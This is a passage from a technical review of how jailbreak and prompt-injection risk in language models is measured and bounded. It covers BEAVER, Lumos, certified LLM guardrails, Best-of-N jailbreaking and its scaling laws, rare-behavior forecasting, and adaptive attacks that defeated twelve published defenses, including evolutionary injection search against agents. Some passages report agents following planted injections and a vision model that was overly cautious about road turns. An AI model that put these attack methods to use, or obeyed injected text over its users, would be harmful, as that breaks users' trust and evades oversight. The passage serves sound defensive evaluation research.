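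In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. A budget of 1,000 tokens was enough for about 70 sampled answers. None was harmful, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer ran from 0 to 5.2 percent. With the same budget, the tree search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The upper limit is about 100,000 times the lower one. The search can prove that a prompt sometimes produces harmful answers, but not that it is safe.

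Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute lower and upper limits on the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer, and a fixed rule sorts the finished ones into acceptable and unacceptable. If the program has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 60 percent and unacceptable ones with a total of 15 percent, the true probability of an acceptable answer lies between 60 and 85 percent. The paper calls a prompt risky when the upper limit is below 90 percent and safe when the lower limit is at least 90 percent, so a "safe" prompt can still get an unacceptable answer up to one time in ten.

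The evaluation sampled 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Each prompt combined one of 32 to 50 requests with an adversarial system prompt from a bank of jailbreak personas and instructions. A Clopper–Pearson bound then used the number of risky prompts in the sample to estimate the minimum share of the whole bank that is risky. In a test for toxic text, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 undecided, so at least 14 percent of the bank is risky for it, with 95 percent confidence. For three of the other four models, this lower bound was between 83 and 90 percent. In a privacy test based on a public archive of Enron emails, a prompt counted as risky if the model revealed an address more than 10 percent of the time. At least 42 percent of the bank was risky for every model in that test.

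The exact calculation finds many more risky prompts than sampling does. On the toxicity prompts, it proved 281 risky for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 52 for a verifier that sampled answers, and it needed about a quarter as many model calls. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and the answers in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing prompt distributions. A Lumos program stores the building blocks of prompts in a graph, draws some of them at random and puts them into a template. In one experiment, Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, had to judge whether a right turn was possible in 200 simulated road scenes per scenario. The turn was possible in every scene. The model answered correctly with a probability between 78 and 88 percent in clear weather, but only 3 to 10 percent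 in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure, though the model erred by being too cautious.

Lumos can also keep the request fixed and randomize the perturbation. It splits a handwritten jailbreak into sentences, inserts random helper instructions between them and places the result before the request. Unlike in randomized smoothing, only the tester adds the random text, so attackers can still send any prefix.

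### Guardrails with a certified miss rate

A guardrail is a filter that blocks or allows each text passing through a system. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) build one from a general-purpose language model by changing only its system prompt. The model always gives the same verdict on the same text, so the only randomness is in which texts the tester draws. The operator sets a limit on the share of attacks the guardrail may miss. The method searches for a system prompt that meets this limit with 90 percent confidence and lets through as many harmless texts as possible.

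The simpler of their two procedures, CPS, prepares 20 candidate prompts and tests them all on the same set of attacks. Testing 20 candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so each has to meet the limit with 99.5 percent confidence, which is hard with little data. The public dataset Deepset left only 149 attacks for certification. To certify a miss rate of at most 10 percent, a candidate can miss no more than five of these (3.4 percent). CPS found no such candidate on Deepset with either of the two models tested.

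The other procedure, CRISP, rewrites the system prompt in response to earlier results. This would normally invalidate the statistics, because repeated feedback lets the search fit the prompt to the attacks used for certification. CRISP therefore limits the feedback. It computes a bound from separate training data and checks it against the certification attacks. If the bound is cautious enough, CRISP reports only that to the search. Otherwise it reports a rounded estimate, and after too many such failures the search has to stop.

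CRISP found a certified prompt in all 12 prompt-injection settings, compared with eight for CPS. The table shows its results with GPT-5.4 mini on BIPIA, a set of documents, some of which contain hidden instructions:

| Limit on missed attacks | Missed on new test data | Harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 78 percent |
| 20 percent | 14 percent | 85 percent |
| 30 percent | 18 percent | 89 percent |

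Jawad and colleagues also redrew the BIPIA data 50 times, using GPT-4o mini as the guardrail. With the miss rate limited to 20 percent, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 runs, and the miss rate on test data stayed within the limit in all 49. With a 30 percent limit, all 50 runs succeeded. The statistics are sound for attacks from the same collection, but a guardrail that may miss one attack in five is weak protection on its own.

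### From the bound to a safe deployment

To conclude from 3,000 clean results that a deployed model will fail on at most 0.1 percent of prompts, one needs three premises:

1. The tested prompts are independent draws from a distribution D.
2. The judge labels the answers correctly.
3. Future prompts also come from D.

Test prompts can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 paraphrases of each of 30 templates, and all the paraphrases of a template pass or fail together, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 9.5 percent. Software such as Lumos can ensure independent draws, but it can't make a small bank of prompts representative. The prompts in the BEAVER tests came from no more than 50 requests per task, and the bound doesn't extend to other requests.

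The bound is weaker if the judge misses harmful answers. If the judge recognizes only half of all harmful answers, a clean sample of 3,000 bounds the true failure rate at about 0.2 percent. If the judge never recognizes a certain kind of harm, the sample gives no bound on that kind.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with people on 6,642 outputs from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss. However, people labeled only outputs that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of them harmful. The study therefore mainly shows that judges raise false alarms on difficult cases. It gives little information about harmful answers that no judge flags, which matter most for an upper bound on failures.

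One could also try to certify the judge. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound a safety judge's error rate using the same examples that trained it. Their bound includes a penalty for the complexity of the training, so they compress the changes that training makes to the model, to 80 bits in one configuration. But the bound holds only while the monitored model and its settings stay the same and future prompts come from the tested distribution.

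That premise can fail without an attacker. Rain alone severely degraded Qwen2-VL's answers about right turns. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer a question only when their stated confidence is above a threshold. When the threshold for Llama 3.1 8B was chosen on school science questions to limit errors to 20 percent, 49.6 percent of the answers it gave to questions about common misconceptions were wrong.

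A safety bound estimated from a sample of prompts applies only to the distribution the sample came from, and attackers change that distribution on purpose. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a small safety classifier labeled 8,584 plain prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk, and was wrong on 21.5 percent. With that many prompts, a Clopper–Pearson bound would put the error rate on plain prompts at no more than about 22 percent. The classifier was wrong on 40.9 percent of 6,404 adversarially rewritten prompts, which the bound would not cover because they come from a different distribution.

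Optimized attacks are an even clearer case. If three million prompts from ordinary users produced no failures, the bound would fall to one in a million. But the sample would almost certainly include no GCG suffix, so the result would be the same whether or not such suffixes work. As in smoothed analysis, the bound would extend, in a looser form, only to attackers who choose prompts much as ordinary users do.

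### Putting jailbreaks in the sample

Testers can sample jailbreaks too. Lamb and colleagues point out that the certified distribution may include adversarial prompts and long conversations, and Wadhwa and colleagues built their distribution entirely from adversarial prompts. This makes a test more relevant to attacks, though how much more depends on which jailbreaks are in the bank.

Lumos provides a direct comparison. Chaudhary and colleagues took ten requests for email addresses from the Enron archive and placed 50 random mixtures of jailbreak instructions before each one. They used BEAVER to bound the probability that the model would not reveal private data, then combined the results for each request. The table shows some of the resulting 95 percent intervals, with and without the jailbreak text:

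| Request | Llama 3.2 3B, plain | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak | Qwen3-4B, plain | Qwen3-4B, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 0.08–1.00 | 0.68–1.00 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.79–1.00 |
| No. 3 | 0.14–1.00 | 0.04–0.95 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.54–1.00 |
| No. 4 | 0.23–1.00 | 0.00–0.56 | 0.00–0.21 | 0.00–0.21 |
| Average of all ten | 0.18–1.00 | 0.39–0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.52–0.76 |

On request no. 4, the jailbreak text lowered Llama's upper limit from 1.00 to 0.56, so the model leaks an address at least 44 percent of the time on average over these prefixes. On six of the ten requests, however, it raised the lower limit, which doesn't prove that it made the model safer. The plain intervals are so wide that they leave most of the probability unresolved, and instructions to return nothing but the address may simply make the possible answers easier to enumerate.

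For Qwen, the jailbreak text changed little. With 50 samples, the statistical margin is at least 0.21, so a request gets an interval of 0.79–1.00 if no samples leak and 0.00–0.21 if all of them do. Qwen had the worst possible interval, 0.00–0.21, on the same three requests with and without the jailbreak text. The paper's headline result, that Qwen has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts, comes entirely from those three requests, and the plain prompts give the same figure.

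Chaudhary and colleagues also sampled one answer per prompt and estimated the probability of a safe answer at between 94 and 99 percent for both models, far above the upper limit of 76 percent for Qwen in the table. They attribute the difference to the models' default settings for choosing tokens, whereas BEAVER covers all possible answers. This doesn't seem to fully explain the requests on which Qwen leaks almost every time, so the two tests may also have counted leaks differently. Two 95 percent confidence intervals can be far apart because the confidence level accounts only for sampling error.

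Even a favorable result would be an average over this bank of jailbreaks. The main jailbreak has five sentences, and each of the bank's 20 helper instructions may or may not appear in each of the four gaps between them. That allows 2^80, or about 10^24, mixtures before counting different orders. If one of them always worked, 50 random draws would almost certainly miss it, and its effect on the average would be negligible. Attackers can also write sentences that aren't in the bank.

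Jawad and colleagues say that their certificate doesn't cover adaptive attackers and that a different mix of attacks can invalidate it. They also tested their guardrails on 30 attacks with up to 100 disguised variants of each, counting an attack as missed if any variant got through. The CRISP guardrail with the 10 percent limit missed at most 7 percent of the attacks. This is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover this result, and the variants came from the same bank for every guardrail.

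An attacker's ability to choose prompts weakens proofs of safety more than proofs of failure. If BEAVER shows that a prompt makes a model reveal an address more than 10 percent of the time, an attacker who sends that prompt to the same model at the same settings can expect the same rate. A low average failure rate does not guarantee that the model is safe on the prompt an attacker chooses.

### Ordinary use

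Sampling bounds suit ordinary chatbot use well, because most users aren't trying to break the model. The bounds require no assumptions about the model's architecture or the shape of the error set. Lumos and the guardrail methods need only the model's answers, so they can test a model behind a paid interface. With a bound of 0.1%, a company that expects a million prompts a day can plan for at most about 1,000 failures. It can also check whether a new version is worse. For a model used in a car, sampling can reveal problems with heavy rain before the car depends on it.

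Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs, and that statistical bounds are therefore the strongest guarantees possible for real deployments. Erase-and-check gives a stronger guarantee for short suffixes, but sampling bounds cover a much wider range of prompts.

Real prompts change over time, so an operator can draw a new sample from recent traffic every week. That sample would include attacks in proportion to their share of traffic, which may be very small. If one prompt in 10,000 comes from an attacker who always succeeds, a sample of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of containing none of that attacker's prompts. The attacker causes 100 failures per million prompts, or 0.01 percent, so the overall failure rate can stay well below 0.1 percent even though every attack succeeds.

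## Rare failures under many attempts

A failure rate of 0.1 percent describes the risk from one prompt, but an attacker whose first prompt fails can send another. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Random noise becomes an attack once someone can repeat it. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request but has a noise error rate μ of 0.1 percent around it, meaning that one in 1,000 randomly misspelled copies gets a harmful answer. If the copies are misspelled independently, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 9.5 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000. An ordinary user's typing errors will almost never trigger that answer, but a program that sends 3,000 misspelled copies probably will.

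Repetition also works against a defender's own noise. According to SmoothLLM's formula, ten copies at q = 10 percent block a suffix with k = 8 about 99.3 percent of the time. The defense draws fresh noise for every query, so an attacker who submits the same prompt 100 times has about a 50 percent chance of getting through at least once. Reusing the same noise for identical prompts would stop exact repeats from helping, but the attacker could get new noise by adding a space.

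### Requests that differ in difficulty

In practice, p varies between requests. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful requests. For ten of them, each attempt succeeds with probability 1 percent, and the other 90 never work. The average p is again 0.1 percent. But after 1,000 attempts on each request, the attacker has almost certainly broken all ten weak ones, so the success rate is 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if every request had the same p. The attacker breaks the easy requests early, and later attempts go to requests that rarely or never work.

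The same holds for any mixture of requests with different values of p. Because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, its average over the requests is at least as large as its value at the average p. If the attempts on each request are independent and equally likely to succeed, then 1 − (1 − p)^N, calculated with the average p, is therefore an upper limit on the average success rate.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the share of requests unbroken after N attempts is 1/(N + 1). After ten attempts, about 9 percent remain, whereas only about 0.1 percent would remain if p were 50 percent for every request. For large N, the unbroken share follows a power law and is roughly proportional to 1/N, so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many requests unbroken.

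The slowdown only affects an attacker who wants the answer to a particular request. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can pick a request at random for each attempt. Each attempt then succeeds with probability equal to the average p, and 1,000 attempts on the list of 100 requests have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) bases an attack on this arithmetic. A program randomly scrambles, alters and capitalizes some of a request's characters while keeping the text readable. It sends the result to the model, has another model grade the answer, and repeats the process with new random changes until an answer is harmful or N attempts have failed. Best-of-N gets past refusals with noise similar to what SmoothLLM uses to break optimized suffixes.

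The tests used 159 harmful requests and models that are now outdated. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 41 percent with 100 altered copies and 78 percent with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it was 50 percent with 100 copies and 89 percent with 10,000. People checked the answers the grader flagged, but they counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete.

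These curves rise far more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same probability p of success. A success rate of 41 percent after 100 attempts corresponds to a p of about 0.5 percent, which would make success practically certain after 10,000. On the Claude and GPT models, 53 to 71 percent of the jailbreaks found in 10,000 attempts came within the first 100.

Some of the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens, so Hughes and colleagues also sent the unaltered request 500 times. On three leading models, the success rate with altered text was 3.5 to 22 times the rate with repetition alone. When they sent a successful altered prompt again, it worked only about 20 percent of the time. Most of these prompts would therefore fall outside the error set E at a threshold of τ = 0.5.

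A run with N = 100 on GPT-4o cost $9. The attack needs no access to the model's parameters or probabilities, but it does need the provider to keep answering. A provider that noticed thousands of garbled copies of the same request could suspend the account.

### A power law and two objections

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate, written here as ASR(N), roughly follows

−log ASR(N) = a × N^(−b).

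When the success rate is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the unbroken share. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would then cut that share in half. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive the power law from the way p varies between requests. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Feng and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests with p below a small number x is then proportional to x^b, so the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−b). Given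 the results of n attempts on each request, the prediction for a larger N is

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^b.

If 40 percent of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and b is 0.5, about 13 percent will be unbroken after 1,000. (A remark in the paper that a small exponent means rapid growth contradicts this formula.)

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns p = 0 to every request for which the first 100 attempts all failed, so it predicts that further attempts on those requests will never succeed.

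Their results also show that a test with one attempt can rank attacks in the wrong order. On GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than trained suffixes on the first attempt but overtook them by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93 percent of requests and the suffixes on 75 percent.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the power law holds only when an attack is weak relative to the model's safety training. A power law needs some requests with p arbitrarily close to zero. A strong attack may give even the safest request a minimum success probability p_min, and the unbroken share then behaves like

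C × N^(−b) × (1 − p_min)^N.

The last factor shrinks exponentially. If p_min is 1 percent, the factor falls below 1 percent by 500 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw this faster decline on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an adversarial suffix in the prompt, while a stronger model stayed close to the power law under attack.

### Biroli's two budgets

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation for the exponential decline. Its model separates N, the number of variations of a request, from M, the number of completions (answers) sampled for each variation. The distinction matters when some variations work more often than others. If one variation in 100 always works and the others never do, trying 100 random variations once each succeeds 63 percent of the time, but sampling 100 completions of one random variation succeeds only 1 percent of the time. If every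 variation works 1 percent of the time, both methods succeed 63 percent of the time.

The model borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers. A completion is harmful with probability

p = e^(−A − B/T),

capped at 1. The barrier A belongs to the request. Each variation draws its own additional barrier B at random, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average A is 2.14. With that A and T = 1, even a perfect variation with B = 0 produces a harmful completion only 12 percent of the time, and a variation with B = 3 does so 0.6 percent of the time.

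An attack on one request fails only if all M completions of all N variations are harmless. Averaging over requests gives

ASR(N, M) = average over requests of 1 − [average over variations of (1 − p)^M]^N.

Five numbers describe a language model's resistance: the average and spread of A across requests, the average and spread of a parameter that controls the typical size of B, and the correlation between A and that parameter.

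Biroli fitted these numbers for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using requests from AdvBench and mostly grids of 100 variations with 300 completions each. A separate run on two of the models, both from the Qwen family, used 10,000 variations with one completion each. Predictions from the grids for the unbroken share in that range were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' formula, fitted to the same first 100 variations, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

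In this model, p is roughly log-normally distributed across requests, so requests with extremely small p are rarer than under any power law. The exponent should therefore keep rising with N. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 variations, without leveling off.

Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest of the 400 requests remains unbroken, the curve follows (1 − p)^N for that request. The exponential decline began later in larger random subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts. With a real p_min, it would begin at the same point regardless of subset size.

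### How much the curves can predict

All four papers average (1 − p)^N, the probability that N attempts at a request all fail, over a set of requests. They differ on how many requests have a p close to zero, where there is the least data. If 1 percent of 159 requests remain unbroken, that is only one or two requests.

Biroli's measurements are strong evidence against a fixed exponent for random noise on these small models. A rising exponent would also explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the easiest models, since success would grow faster than the early data suggest. But Biroli did not test optimized suffixes, so the faster decline that Halder and colleagues found with those suffixes could still be real.

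Most of Biroli's tests added Gaussian noise to embeddings, which someone typing a prompt can't do, but a smaller test with altered characters supported the same structure. The labels are another weakness, since people agreed with only 14 percent of the main judge's harmful verdicts in an audit of one model's completions. People agreed with a stricter judge 79 percent of the time, and using it changed the fitted numbers but not the quality of the extrapolation.

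The model leaves out attacks such as GCG and PAIR, which use earlier results to choose the next attempt. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* covers such guided attacks and proposes a different curve, in which success rises with the attacker's computing effort and then levels off.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer whose test of 1,000 prompts found no failures may still want to know how likely a failure is among a million future prompts. Confidence bounds from the sample limit the average failure rate but don't show how bad the worst prompt will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the likelihood of a failure from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that has produced only refusals can still have an elicitation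 probability of one in a million, and the highest values in a test help predict the even higher ones that future prompts will have.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it. If the same line holds for higher scores, −log p for the highest-scoring of n prompts shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

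For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 should reach 10^−4.5, and one in a million should reach about 10^−2.53, or one in 340. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have produced no failures.

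Jones and colleagues tested this with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the target was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability can be computed directly. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some were far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

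A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term and estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling. The method correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above one half.

Like the sampling bounds, the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse tests to adversaries who don't adapt, and they note that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

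### Estimating probabilities that sampling can't reach

Low-probability estimation is the related problem of estimating how often inputs from a given distribution trigger a rare output. In Wu and Hilton's experiment, the best-performing methods favored inputs that trigger the output when sampling, then weighted each input to correct for this. If the sampling makes an input 1,000 times as likely, and that input triggers the output, it counts as 1/1,000 of a success.

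Steering still requires finding at least one input that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton also tried a method without this requirement. It splits the model's final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent. From 65,536 inputs, this produces about 4 billion artificial activations, and the method uses the share that would trigger the output as its estimate. This method outperformed plain sampling but not the steered methods.

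Comparing such methods requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The formula is undefined when the estimate, q, is zero, which often happens when a search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

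Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduce an estimator that works on activations. It divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to triggering the output and generates new ones that are at least as close.

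On the small models from the original experiment, the ranking of the methods depended on how errors were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the stepwise method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that recombines activations did better than the stepwise one because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer this bias, whereas a user who wants few false alarms may prefer the stepwise method.

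These estimates also hold only for the chosen distribution, and an attacker doesn't have to draw from it. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives some probability to every input the model could receive. But ruling out every bad suffix in the suffix-counting example would require an estimate below 10^−94, and the experiments only covered probabilities down to 10^−9.

### Success by number of attempts on recent models

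Some developers publish attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the reports that describe their tests of a new model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections from the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that older model 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would be 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100.

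The results also depend on what the model is doing. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

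Newer Claude models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, released in July 2026. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, which is still compatible with success in up to 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

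A test from October 2026 gives a less favorable picture of other models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) ran seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks with text planted in web pages. The attacker started with a fixed injection and could revise it in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total. The last column below shows the upper limit from 1 − (1 − p)^64, which would apply if all 64 attempts were independent and only as good as the first:

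| Model | First attempt | Up to 64 attempts | Limit without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the measured rate is far above the limit. Repetition alone can't explain this, so the revised injections must have been better than the original ones. A forecast based on first attempts would have been much too low. For Sonnet 5, the rate is below the limit, as expected if tasks differ widely in difficulty.

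Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 81 percent of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 41 percent with Sonnet 5. When the attack had to make the agent change something in an application, the rates fell to 29 and 8 percent.

More attempts don't always produce many more successes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, an automated attack that refines its prompts step by step. The first step produced 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1, and few came after the third. This pattern alone doesn't show that refinement is useless, because attacks using easy requests would succeed first even if later prompts were equally good. But the most effective attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, which doesn't refine its prompts.

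## What optimized attacks show about defenses tested with weaker ones

A defense can pass a test because it works or because the attack was weak. When researchers designed attacks around particular published defenses, attack success rates that had been close to zero often rose above 90 percent. Defenses that add random noise held up much better against one such attack. That result is hard to interpret, because noise can keep a search from finding harmful prompts that would still work.

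### Limits from above and below

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, and an attacker may append any 20 tokens to each. The worst-case robustness R is the share of requests for which no suffix works. Trying all 10^94 suffixes is impossible, so the tester can only limit R from two sides. If an attack succeeds on a share a of the requests, and a certificate covers a share c, then

c ≤ R ≤ 1 − a.

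If the attack breaks five of 100 requests and the certificate covers ten, R lies between 10 and 95 percent. The attack's failures on the other 95 requests don't narrow this range, because the search may have missed suffixes that work. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit and a better proof could raise the lower one, but neither limit is an estimate of R. According to Nasr and colleagues, an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

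If the defense is randomized, the tester must also decide how often a suffix has to succeed before it counts as working, just as the error set needs a threshold τ.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three change the prompt, three train the model on example attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker.

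Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses in four ways: with gradient methods, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, an evolutionary search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and human attackers. All four involve proposing prompts, scoring them, keeping the best and revising them. For each defense, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

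Their most detailed results are for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as chat and email while reading text that may contain an injection. AgentDojo supplies a fixed injection template. The evolutionary search instead developed an injection for each of 80 test cases, with up to 800 queries per case. The table shows some of the success rates, along with the median number of queries before the first success, which leaves out the cases where the search failed:

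| Defense | Model | Fixed template | Search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |

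Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. The fixed template's 1 percent success rate against Spotlighting was measured on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the template succeeded on that model only 5 percent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed the template's success rate.

Without any defense, GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the fixed template, but the search succeeded in three quarters of cases. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 47 percent, a larger drop than chance would normally produce with 80 cases. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that such defenses add no robustness. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

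PIGuard, a filter, also kept some of its protection, but it cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 percent.

The trained attacker succeeded on every jailbreak request against Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains the model on harmful examples. *Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 paper on defenses that monitor a model's internal activations, cites other researchers who reached a 100 percent success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. That attack manipulated embeddings, which an ordinary user can't do, but the attack by Nasr and colleagues used only text.

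### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

People and the evolutionary search were both tried on 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try a scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two scored below the search. A developer who had tested only with the search would have missed nearly a third of the scenarios that people could break.

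Some of the test conditions favored the attacker. In the tests of filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a deployed product might not reveal. The study also left out defenses that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. In most of the study's scenarios, an injection could not change such a plan. Those defenses work only for some tasks, because an agent often has to read such text before it can decide what to do.

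None of the 12 defenses uses randomized smoothing, so the study doesn't test smoothing certificates, though it is strong evidence against evaluating defenses with weak attacks. The closest case is MELON, described as provable in the title of its paper. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. This implicitly assumes the attacker doesn't know about the substitute. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 percent of cases without that knowledge and in 95 percent with it.

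### When the attacker knows about the defense

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues tested smoothing defenses with I²-GCG, a white-box attack that appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and optimizes them against the complete system, including the defense. They used 50 requests from AdvBench.

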